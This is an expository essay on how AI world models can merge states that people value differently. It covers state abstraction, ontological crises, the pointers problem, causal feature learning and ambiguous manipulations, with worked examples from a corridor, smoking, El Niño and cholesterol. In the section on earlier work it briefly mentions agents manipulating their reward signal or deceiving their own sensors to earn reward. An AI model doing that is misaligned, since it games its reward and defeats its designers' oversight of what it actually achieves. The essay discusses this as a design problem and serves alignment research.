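# When an AI's World Model Merges States That Humans Value Differently

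## What it means for a world model to merge a distinction

A bedside monitor that registers only movement gives the same reading, "not moving", for a patient who is asleep and a patient who has died. The reading is correct for both, but a machine that uses only this reading to decide whether to dim the lights or call a nurse has to treat the two patients alike.

Artificial agents that plan ahead face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Such an agent has a *world model*, which is the set of variables and probabilities it uses to describe its situation and predict what its actions will do. No usable model has a separate entry for every way the world could be, so each entry stands for many situations. A *cell* is a set of states that a model treats as the same. A model *merges* two states when it puts them in one cell and another model keeps them apart. The monitor's model, for example, merges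 sleep and death, which a nurse's model keeps apart. The *split* of a cell is the probability of each state in it, given that one of them occurred. On an ordinary ward, the split of the monitor's cell favors sleep, because most patients who are not moving are asleep.

Decision theorists describe what a person wants with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each state a number, higher for states the person prefers. If one cell contains states with different numbers, the agent cannot tell from its model how good the situation is for the person, however well it predicts which cell comes next. This matters for AI safety because designers could give an agent the correct utility function and the agent could still be unable to apply it.

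A world model has to merge some states for planning to be practical. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) gives the example of a driver on the way to a grocery store, who can plan with a rough idea of where the car is in the city and leave speed and lane to the skill of driving. Researchers call this kind of grouping state abstraction, and their methods differ mainly in what information they keep. Some keep enough to reconstruct the original camera image, while others keep only what matters for choosing an action. A strict version, bisimulation, allows two states to be merged only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of states. The looser value equivalence principle, from *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues,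 2020), requires only that planning with the model update estimates of long-run value in the same way as planning with the real environment would, for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

These standards preserve the distinctions relevant to a reward, or a family of value functions, that somebody has specified. If the ward's software were rewarded for quiet rooms, bisimulation would still separate sleep from death, because a sleeping patient eventually wakes and makes noise. To predict accurately, a model must draw some distinctions even if nobody rewards them, but it need not draw all of them. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a model's internal state can be good enough to predict future observations and still discard distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action. A patient in pain who cannot show it might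 produce the same readings for weeks as a patient at ease. Experiments are needed to determine whether capable AI systems merge states that people distinguish.

### When the AI's cells are enough

Let w be a state of the world, described in as much detail as anyone could need. The map a sends each state to one of the AI's cells, a(w), and the map h sends it to a human concept, h(w), such as "asleep" or "dead". The person's utility function U is defined on these concepts, so w is worth U(h(w)) to the person.

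The AI can compute this number from its own cells if and only if any two states with the same a-value have the same value of U(h). In symbols, for every pair of states w and w′:

if a(w) = a(w′), then U(h(w)) = U(h(w′)).

Suppose some rule V gives each cell a number that always matches the person's utility. Two states in the same cell receive the same number, so they must have the same utility. Conversely, suppose all the states in each cell have the same utility. Then a rule that assigns each cell that shared utility always matches the person's utility.

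The AI's world model only has to preserve each *value-relevant distinction*, a difference between two states to which the human gives different utilities. It can merge other states that the person tells apart. For example, a nurse distinguishes a patient asleep on the left side from one asleep on the back, but if the nurse does not care which it is, a model that merges the two states loses no information needed to compute U.

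Whether a model passes the test depends on where the boundaries between its cells run, so extra detail does not help by itself. A monitor that logs the position of a motionless body to the millimetre could have thousands of cells, each of which includes states where the patient is alive and states where the patient is dead. A model with only two cells, "alive" and "dead", would pass for a person who cares only about survival.

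The map h can also cause problems. A person's utility is defined over the concepts that person uses, and *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that a machine can misread someone's preferences if it assumes these concepts match its own. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through an unlocked building. Alice does not know that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who overlooks her ignorance wrongly concludes that she prefers the fast-food place.

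In this case the human merges two states, locked and unlocked, and the machine has the finer model. Rane and colleagues simulated this situation in mazes and tested two programs that infer a person's rewards from their route. When a simulated walker ignored the passages, the program that inferred only rewards inferred the wrong goal with high confidence. The program that inferred concepts and rewards together identified the right goal, even though the walker had reached it in only one of three demonstrations. When 100 human participants made the same inferences, they also took into account what the walker had failed to notice.

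An AI can have all the cells it needs and still learn the wrong U because it has the wrong h. The computability condition covers only the easier case, where U and h are given and the only question is whether the AI's cells can represent them.

### What an average leaves over

Some versions of decision theory rule out this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry explains that in Leonard Savage's theory, the description of an outcome must specify everything that matters for evaluating it. If lemonade is better on a hot day, the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade this weekend." An agent cannot meet this requirement if its world model merges states that differ in ways that matter for their evaluation.

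Richard Jeffrey's theory is more forgiving. Jeffrey lets a coarse description have a value of its own, which depends on the different ways in which it could be true and on how probable each of them is. Applied to a cell c, Jeffrey's equation gives the averaging rule:

V(c) = the sum, over all states w in c, of P(w | c) × U(h(w)).

Here P(w | c), the split, is the probability of the state given the cell. In an example of a ward with invented figures, a person assigns utility 1 to a living patient and 0 to a dead one.

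| Patient | Monitor's cell | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and moving | moving | 0.50 | 1 |
| Asleep | not moving | 0.45 | 1 |
| Dead | not moving | 0.05 | 0 |

Nine in ten of the motionless patients are asleep, so "not moving" gets the value 0.9, although this person doesn't assign that value to any patient on the ward. The Averaging axiom in Jeffrey's theory requires that the value of a description covering two incompatible possibilities of unequal value fall strictly between their values. So whenever a cell merges one better state and one worse state, and both are possible, the cell's value is wrong for both.

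If the agent assigns a number m to the cell, its average squared error is the variance of the utility inside the cell plus the square of the gap between m and the cell's average utility. Setting m equal to the average removes the second term, so the average is the best single number by this measure. The variance remains, and no calculation on the AI's cells can remove it. It is zero only when all the states in the cell with nonzero probability have the same utility, which is the computability condition restricted to those states.

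Within the "not moving" cell, the variance of the person's utility is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. That cell comes up half the time and the other cell has no variance, so the leftover error across the ward is 0.045. The total variance of the person's utility is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. So even though the monitor never gives a false reading, about 95 percent of the variation in what this person cares about lies within a single cell, where the model can't detect it.

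An agent does not always need the exact value of a situation to rank its actions. It can rank them correctly using the average when the split stays the same whichever available action it takes. Jeffrey's equation does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the probabilities are conditional on the option being evaluated, so different actions may come with different splits.

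Work on planning algorithms uses much the same rule. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) give a merged state a weighted average of its members' rewards, where the weights can be any probability distribution. They prove that merging does limited harm if the merged states are nearly equal in value. Suppose that for every action, the long-run reward from taking it and then acting as well as possible differs by at most ε between merged states. The plan made in the merged model then falls short of the best plan by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ, a number below 1, is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one.

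With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this limits the loss to 2 out of a maximum total of 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the limit is 200, which is useless because the maximum total is only 100. Small differences within a cell are therefore tolerable for an agent with a short horizon, but may not be for one that plans far ahead. The theorem gives no useful limit for a cell that merges sleep and death, because the difference between them is as large as the scale allows.

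A low average error can also hide an error on the one state that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that optimize the world according to values that agree with a human's almost everywhere. Its smallest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The human assigns 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states where only one turns, and 0 to both turning, which makes them crash. An agent that agrees on the first three states but assigns 1.0 to the crash passes a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the states, and then aims for the crash.

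Averaging cannot produce an error quite that perverse, because a cell's value never exceeds that of its best member. It can come close if the best and worst states share a cell. In a variant of the example, the agent's model registers only that the two switches match when they do, so it merges "both straight" with "both turn". With a 90:10 split in favour of straight, the cell is worth 0.81. That beats 0.7, so the agent picks it and accepts a one-in-ten chance of a crash. With a 70:30 split, the cell is worth 0.63, and the agent sends a train on a needless detour. An agent that could tell the two states apart would set both switches to straight and get 0.9. By the strict definition that Cross and colleagues use, the merged agent's values are not catastrophic, because an optimizer might land on the good member of the cell, although nothing in the agent's model makes it do so.

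### Where the problem was first stated

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early statement of the problem. Programmers write a utility function for a model they understand, and the agent later replaces that model with a more accurate one. The old function may then have no definite meaning. For example, suppose an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined in terms of moving atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and might not appear at all, it is no longer obvious how to score a state. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model.

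One way to avoid this problem is to define utility over the agent's sensor inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reached a similar problem from the opposite worry, that agents would deceive their own sensors to earn reward. To prevent this, Hibbard defined utility over the learned model. Since nobody knows in advance what that model will contain, the designer supplies specifications, such as a description and some pictures of a person, and the agent looks for a structure in its model that fits them. Hibbard acknowledged that there may be no such structure, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. If the model contains the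 right variable but the agent is unsure of its value, Hibbard weights the utilities by their probabilities, much as Jeffrey does. This doesn't help when the model lacks the variable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, later used de Blanc's term for the case in which objects people value turn out not to be part of better models.

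*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the human side and treats human values as a function of latent variables in the human's own world model. A person infers these variables rather than observing them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables, while the light that reaches the eye is not. People care about the real values of these variables, not only their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's model, these variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means here.

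Wentworth argues that an AI planning with the human's model may predict badly, because that model may be inaccurate, while a better model of the AI's own may lack the variables that the human's utility depends on. Asking people to approve each action does not solve this problem, since an action may not fit the human's model at all. A premodern thinker's world model, for example, might have had no place for genetic engineering. There is some room for optimism in the case of trees. Wentworth expects that even an alien would recognize trees as a pattern, because examining one tree tells you something about the next.

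The pointers problem covers more than merging. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Writing U(h(w)) assumes that a map h takes every state of the world to the human concept that applies, and for ghosts there may be no such map. A merged cell is a more tractable failure because the human concept refers to something real, but the AI's model has no boundary there.

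### A corridor with four squares or five

The 2011 paper also contains a worked example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares, and it needs a utility for each.

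In the paper, de Blanc looks for two probabilistic maps, one from the five-square model to the four-square model and one back. The test of a pair of maps starts with a square in the five-square model, translates it into the four-square model, predicts the result of a move there and translates that result back. The answer should be close to what the five-square model predicts directly. The same must hold when starting from the four-square model, so that each model can simulate the other. The two models should also agree on what the sensors will show. A single score adds up all the mismatches, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. De Blanc searched for the best pair by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score, and reports the best result of ten runs.

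The mapping works for the original goal. The ends of the long corridor map to the ends of the old model, the second and fourth squares map to the old model's two inner squares, and the middle square maps to those same two squares with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end of the long corridor gets utility 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would have chosen.

The middle square divides almost evenly because an agent can reach it in two steps from either end of the real corridor. A four-square model places the agent on the third square if it started from the left end and on the second if it started from the right.

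In the reverse case, which de Blanc did not work through, the human has the five-square model and wants the agent on the middle square, while the AI's model has only four squares. The map for this direction is in the paper, and each column below shows how one of the AI's squares divides among the human's five.

| Human's square | AI's square 1 | AI's square 2 | AI's square 3 | AI's square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
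| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the middle square has utility 1, so the AI's squares receive the middle-row values 0, 0.270, 0.283 and 0. The AI's two inner squares each combine a share of the goal with a larger share of a neighbouring square that the human does not want, so no single AI square corresponds to the goal.

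The 0.270 and the other numbers are matching weights. Hill-climbing found them because they let two small models imitate each other, and a different definition of a good match could have given different weights. They don't come from observing an agent in a corridor, so 0.270 is not the chance that an agent on its second square is really in the middle.

The gap between 0.270 and 0.283 is meaningless. Flipping both corridors left to right leaves the score of every pair of maps unchanged, so the mirror image of this table is an equally good solution, and it gives the higher value to the AI's second square. But an agent that maximizes utility will still act on the gap and head for its third square. If it starts from the left end, it takes two steps and happens to reach the goal in the middle, but from the right end it takes one step and stops next to the goal.

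De Blanc writes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true of the four-square model, where each square returns to itself with a weight of at least 0.85. But the middle of the five-square corridor returns to itself with a weight of only 0.276, less than either of its neighbours receives. The method therefore loses the most information at the one place this human cares about. The loss did not show with the original goal, which the agent's sensors can detect directly. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and takes too much computation for large models.

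The most direct response is *refinement*, which divides a cell into smaller ones so that the model can represent the distinction. In this example, refinement gives the AI a fifth square. Another response keeps the cells as they are and assigns probabilities to how each one divides, so that the agent can account for its uncertainty about whether its second square is the middle. The last is *deferral*, in which the AI leaves the choice to a human instead of acting on its own evaluation.

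## A learning algorithm that groups early death with late death

The designer of De Blanc's corridor agent chose its four squares. Many systems instead learn their cells from data, and a statistically sound grouping may combine things that a person would never put together. Causal feature learning is a clear example because its rules for merging are short and don't refer to anyone's preferences. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt introduced it in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014).

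The method starts with a detailed cause and a detailed effect, such as wind speeds and sea temperatures across a stretch of ocean, and looks for a few broad categories that capture how one affects the other. It relies on interventions, which set the cause from outside instead of just observing it. Two causes belong together if setting either one gives every possible effect the same probability. Two effects e₁ and e₂ belong together if they are equally likely under every intervention:

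P(e₁ | do(c)) = P(e₂ | do(c)), for every value c of the cause.

The 2014 paper also proves a Causal Coarsening Theorem. For almost all probability distributions, the groups of causes that a researcher finds by observation alone are either the right causal groups or smaller pieces of them. The researcher can therefore run fewer expensive experiments by grouping the observations first and then testing one value per group instead of every value. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), by the same three researchers, extends the theorem to effects.

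Kinney and Watson (2020) object in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that these rules can produce categories nobody would want. In their invented example, a person chooses to smoke Marlboro, smoke another brand or not smoke, and the effect is the person's age at death. Each entry below gives the probability of dying in an age band, with the person's utility in brackets.

| Choice | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over |
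|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1100) | 0.698 (2100) | 0.026 (2150) |
| Other brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1050) | 0.702 (2050) | 0.024 (2145) |
| Not smoking | 0.001 (−1000) | 0.05 (1000) | 0.948 (2000) | 0.001 (2050) |

In every row, death before 50 and death at 90 or over are equally likely, so the algorithm merges them into a single effect, even though they are this person's worst and best outcomes. It keeps Marlboro separate from other brands because their probabilities differ by up to 0.004. Kinney and Watson consider both results mistakes, since for many practical purposes we need to distinguish early death from late death but not Marlboro smokers from other smokers.

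### When the merge costs nothing

The merged category is odd, but Kinney and Watson do not calculate how much someone would lose by using it to make a decision. The rest of this subsection goes beyond their paper and shows that the loss is zero for the three choices in the table.

Not smoking has an expected utility of 1947.05 when all four age bands are separate. In the merged model, a non-smoker has a 0.002 probability of landing in the combined cell. The two halves are equally likely, so the cell is worth the average of −1000 and 2050, which is 525. It contributes 0.002 × 525, or 1.05, to the total. The separate bands contribute −1 and 2.05, which also sum to 1.05, so the total is still 1947.05. The totals in the other two rows are also unchanged.

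The reason is general. Let x be an action, c a cell and w a state, and let the utility U depend on both the action and the state, as it does here. Then the expected utility of x is

the sum, over all cells c, of P(c | x) × [the sum, over all states w in c, of P(w | c, x) × U(x, w)].

A merged model supplies the probability of each cell, P(c | x), but not the split, P(w | c, x). If the split is the same for every available action, which we call a *constant split*, a single set of numbers q(w | c) can replace P(w | c, x). The agent can then compute the inner sum from q and the utilities, and get the exact expected utility.

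This holds for any utility function, so a person who loved early death and hated old age could use the merged smoking model just as safely. Causal feature learning requires the merged outcomes to have equal probabilities, but a fixed ratio between them is enough for this purpose. If early death were twice as likely as late death in every row, the agent could use weights of two-thirds and one-third. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives a related definition of "effect-focused" abstraction, which allows a model to merge values that their causes affect in the same way.

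Grouping early death with late death becomes a problem when the list of actions changes. Suppose a new treatment makes every Marlboro smoker who would have died early die late instead, and has no other effect.

| Choice | Before 50 | 90 or over | Merged cell | True expected utility | Merged model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not smoking | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1947.05 | 1947.05 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 1729.32 | 1729.32 |
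| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 1772.00 | 1772.00 |
| Marlboro with treatment | 0 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 1852.60 | 1772.00 |

The treatment moves a probability of 0.026 from an outcome worth −950 to one worth 2150, so its value is 0.026 × 3100, or 80.6. In the merged model it has no effect, because the probability of the combined cell stays at 0.052. For a cell with two states, the error is the probability of the cell, times the shift in how that probability is split between the states, times their difference in utility. Here that is 0.052 × 0.5 × 3100, which is also 80.6.

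This mistake does no harm to a person who is willing to give up smoking, since not smoking is still the best choice, but it could do a lot of harm to someone who will smoke Marlboro regardless. An agent that used the merged model to advise this smoker would advise against the treatment if it had any cost. It would also recommend a cigarette that was only 5 units more pleasant but turned late deaths into early ones. The merged model assigns that cigarette a value of 1777, but its true value is 1696.4, lower than any choice in the original table.

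If the algorithm ran again with data on the treatment, it would separate the two ages, because their probabilities in the new row are 0 and 0.052. So the danger is in applying a model to actions that were missing from the data it was learned from. Agents that gain new abilities will do this often, and some of those abilities may change a split that was previously constant.

An agent's earlier moves can also change the split between merged states. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with five states and two actions, a and b. The agent's first move takes it to one of two states, which the model merges. Taking action a next earns a reward of 0 if the first move was a and 1 if it was b, so the reward depends on a move that the merged state does not record. If the model gives the two states equal weights,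 it predicts a reward of 0.5 for action a, which is wrong after either first move. The agent also has no reason to choose its first move for the sake of later rewards, because in its model both moves lead to the same state.

### Merging by what a person wants

Kinney and Watson's remedy, pragmatic causal feature learning, uses the person's utilities to decide what to merge. It merges two effects only if the person gives them the same utility whatever the cause. In the smoking example, the four ages at death have different utilities, so they stay separate. It merges two causes if both maximize expected utility or if neither does, which leaves at most two groups, the best choices and everything else. Marlboro is grouped with the other brands because smoking any brand is worse than not smoking.

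The algorithm needs a record of causes and effects, the person's utility for each pair, and a standard clustering program. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the expected utility of each cause by fitting a regression of utility on cause.
2. Cluster the causes whose estimates match.
3. For each effect, list the utility it would have in combination with each cause in the data.
4. Cluster the effects whose lists match.

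These steps use only observations. To get the causal version, a researcher then intervenes on each group of causes, calculates its true expected utility and separates the best from the others. Kinney and Watson prove that observation misleads this procedure only in a set of cases with measure zero. The original method has the same guarantee. They add that either guarantee means little to anyone who doubts that this measure reflects which distributions are likely to occur.

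Both algorithms ran on 10,000 simulated samples. The cause and the effect could each be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a hidden variable influenced both. Effects −2 and 2 were equally likely under every cause, and each effect was as likely under cause −1 as under cause 1, so the original algorithm merged both pairs. The pragmatic algorithm merged effects −1 and 1, whose utilities always matched, and causes −2 and 2, which both had an expected utility of 2.25.

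The original algorithm's grouping of the effects was harmless in this test because the split was constant, but its grouping of the causes was not. Causes −1 and 1 have the same consequences, but the person values those consequences differently depending on the cause, so −1 is worth 4.50 and 1 is worth 7.50. An agent told only to pick "−1 or 1" could end up 3 units below the best available choice. The test is modest, since Kinney and Watson supplied the exact utilities and chose numbers for which the right groups were known in advance. It shows that the algorithm can recover those groups from noisy data.

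Their second test used real data that Chalupka and colleagues had studied. The data consist of 13,140 weekly records of wind speed and sea surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific, each a grid of 9 by 55 measurements. The original algorithm found four wind patterns. One, a westerly wind at the equator, causes the warm water of El Niño, and another causes the cold water of La Niña. For the pragmatic version, Kinney and Watson invented an agent that strongly prefers a temperature of 26°C. By their formula, a reading of exactly 26.0 is worth about 3, a reading a tenth of a degree away is worth about 1.4, and anything further away is worth less than 0.

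The researchers asked the pragmatic algorithm for four clusters, but it found only one distinct wind pattern, an extreme form of the westerly wind behind El Niño. They interpret this to mean that the agent is highly averse to El Niño and relatively unconcerned about other weather. This also shows how a model built around one person's values can fail somebody else. Someone whose livelihood depended on La Niña would need the model to distinguish a wind pattern that the original algorithm identified but the pragmatic one merged with the rest.

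The original algorithm's merges are therefore safe for anyone's utilities, but only for the actions in its data. If utility depends on the effect alone, the pragmatic algorithm's merges remain safe when any new action is added, as long as the utilities are the ones it started with.

The method's rule for causes is more fragile. Treated Marlboro smoking, at 1852.6, is still worse than not smoking, so the rule would group it with untreated smoking. The model would keep early and late death apart, but a committed smoker couldn't use it to decide whether to have the treatment. To avoid this, someone would have to rerun the method with quitting removed from the options.

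The larger drawback is that someone must supply the utilities before the model is built, one for every detailed combination of cause and effect. This is easy for twelve combinations of smoking habit and age, but a person who could do it for every state of the world would have little need for a coarse model. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) presents a method that doesn't use utilities. It compresses a cause as far as possible while keeping a chosen amount of control over a chosen target. It could merge Marlboro with the other brands simply because their effects are so similar. But a user still has to choose the target, and that choice reflects what the user cares about.

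Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method makes the problem trivial. If the algorithm starts from what an agent cares about, perhaps it discovers nothing about the world and merely "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent." They reply that discovery is always directed at goals, including the discovery of which large-scale categories matter.

This reply is open to dispute as an account of science. The original algorithm found El Niño and La Niña without any utilities, and a climate scientist would probably want both categories regardless of which temperature they preferred. The objection is weaker for an AI that is supposed to serve a particular person, because the purpose of its model is to preserve that person's interests. In practice, though, the designers may not know those interests when they build the model, and the interests may change afterwards.

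### Models built for one reward and models built for many

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents with rewards, has a similar problem. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman classified state abstractions by what merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes the five types, listed here from strictest to loosest.

| What merged states must share | Is the best plan in the merged model also best in the full one? |
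|---|---|
| Immediate rewards and the chances of moving to each group | Yes |
| The long-run value of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| The long-run value of every action, with the best choices afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

All five types depend on the reward, including bisimulation, the strictest. In Walsh and colleagues' example, an agent moves around a grid where each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. They try the last three types. The first of these keeps both positions and the colour, the second keeps the two positions, and the third keeps only the horizontal position and leads to a bad plan. None of them keeps the counter, because its reading never affects the reward. If a later task rewarded a particular reading, an agent with any of these models couldn't aim for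 it.

Walsh and colleagues want to reuse abstractions in new tasks, so they sample several training tasks and keep every feature that at least one task requires. The rule is cautious, but they warn that the features may still be insufficient if the sample is small or the new task is rare. The procedure could easily miss a human concern that seldom comes up in training.

Some recent methods discard even more. In *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, Cao and Zhou (2024) keep only the difference in value between actions. They point to work on hospital discharge, where the order in which patients should leave depends on how much another day in hospital would change each patient's risk of readmission, not on how high that risk is. But a patient who asked how likely they were to be readmitted would need information that the abstraction can discard.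 *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also builds each abstraction for a stated property, and remarks that no automated method can be expected to work for every decision process regardless of the property.

Value-equivalent models can be adjusted more gradually. Grimm and colleagues prove that each addition to the chosen sets of policies and value functions can only narrow the range of acceptable models. If the sets cover every policy and every function, only a perfect model remains. Their formula gives an upper limit on the number of dimensions in which an acceptable model of the environment's transitions can vary. For three states, two actions and enough policies to cover both actions, the limit is 6 with two independent value functions and 0 with three.

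Designers accept a narrower model because it makes better use of limited capacity. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments on small tasks, such as moving through four rooms or balancing a pole, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when the models had to be simple. The researchers also count MuZero, a system that plans with a learned model, as an example of the principle. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model struggles to evaluate policies it has not seen, though MuZero's search partly compensates by favouring actions for which the model is more accurate. The experiment changed the policy but not the reward, so it does not directly measure what happens when the goal changes. Still, the model was unreliable even under this smaller change.

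Behavioral foundation models train without any reward and are meant to produce a policy for whatever reward a user later supplies. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works only for a family of rewards, those close to a weighted sum of the features the model uses to describe each state. The features of a state s are a list of numbers φ(s), a task is a list of weights z, and the weighted sum is φ(s) · z. If two states have the same features, every reward in this family is the same for both, so a person who values them differently has a reward outside the family.

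The features can also become less useful during training. Jajoo and colleagues found that training a model only to predict its own next features made the features of different states more alike, which shrank the set of rewards the model could serve. Adding a penalty that favoured diverse features prevented this, and the resulting agents matched or beat those from more complicated methods. But the penalty keeps states apart in general and doesn't target the differences that matter to a particular person.

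To fit a new reward, these models usually choose the weights that minimize the average squared error over a set of states. In the simplest case, where each feature marks whether a state is in a particular cell, this gives the averaging rule again, with each state weighted by how often it appears in the data. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies a related weakness. A good fit across all states can still be inaccurate for high rewards, and the agent may then choose a worse policy than the model could have offered.

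The user also has to tell the model what the reward is. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that current methods require a set of states already labeled with rewards. If the reward is a user's direct feedback, no such set exists, and the agent has to try things out to learn what the user likes. Bagot proposes using the model to choose what to try. For a person who cares whether death comes early or late, learning by trial would be a poor substitute for a model that already distinguished the two.

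A more hopeful argument is that broad competence forces an agent to keep most distinctions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment changes. Their proof uses a procedure that recovers the model from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from agents that act partly at random is less accurate.

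The original theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it doesn't apply to a distinction that the agent's sensors miss. It is also weak for rare events. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a proportion. Suppose that an agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent at goals of up to 101 steps. For an event with a probability of 0.001, which is the non-smoker's chance of dying before 50, the permitted error is about 0.0047. That is nearly five times the probability itself, so the theorem would allow such an agent to have learned nothing about the event at all.

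## Total cholesterol and cheap insurance plans: keeping odds on what was merged

The smoking model merged two outcomes. A model can also merge two actions, and then an instruction in the model's terms doesn't specify which one to take. A common example is total cholesterol, the sum of the cholesterol in a person's blood, most of which travels in two kinds of particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). LDL causes heart disease, while people with more HDL tend to have less heart disease. A treatment could raise total cholesterol by adding LDL, HDL or some of each, with different effects on the patient's heart.

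Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call this an ambiguous manipulation. Someone sets a variable to a definite value, but that value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effects. The figures in their example are invented. The population shares below follow from their assumption that one person in five has high HDL and, independently, two in five have high LDL.

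| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The risk across the whole population is about 0.48. A drug that sets everyone's total cholesterol to medium could cut this to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on how the drug works.

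Spirtes and Scheines list four ways to answer the question "What does setting total cholesterol to medium do to heart disease?" A researcher could report both figures, put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or reply "can't tell". The researcher could also report only one of the figures, which is misleading, and a randomized trial would produce this kind of answer. A trial of a drug that worked through HDL would find a risk of 0.1, but its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on heart disease.

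Whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on the effect in question. If heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, it wouldn't matter whether a drug changed the total through HDL or LDL. The same drug could still have an unpredictable effect on a disease that only HDL causes.

Allowing for ambiguity also reduces what researchers can learn from data. Spirtes and Scheines imagine a study that measures total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, one caused by HDL and one by LDL. There are twelve questions about how changing one of these variables would affect another. If the researchers assume that no manipulation is ambiguous, the data appear to settle six of them, but without that assumption the number falls to two. Two of the four lost answers were wrong anyway, since changing total cholesterol was supposed to affect neither of the other diseases.

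### Does raising HDL protect the heart?

Spirtes and Scheines assumed that HDL prevents heart disease, and doctors long called it "good cholesterol". Drug trials have since cast doubt on this. *HDL Function Versus Small Dense LDL*, a 2025 review, describes two large trials of niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL. In AIM-HIGH (2011), niacin raised HDL cholesterol from about 35 to 42 mg/dL in patients already taking statins but did not reduce cardiovascular events, and the organizers stopped the trial early. In HPS2-THRIVE (2014), which enrolled over 25,000 people, a rise of about 6 mg/dL brought no significant benefit.

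CETP inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, raise HDL much further. *Metabolic Memory in Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2026 review, reports no cardiovascular benefit attributable to the rise. One of these drugs, anacetrapib, modestly reduced risk, but *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* (2025) attributes this to a fall in other cholesterol. People who inherit variants that raise HDL also don't have the lower rate of heart attacks that observational studies would predict. Very high HDL is even associated with higher mortality. *Genetic testing in individuals with extreme HDL-C levels* (2026) cites a study in which men with at least 3.0 mmol/L had twice the risk of dying.

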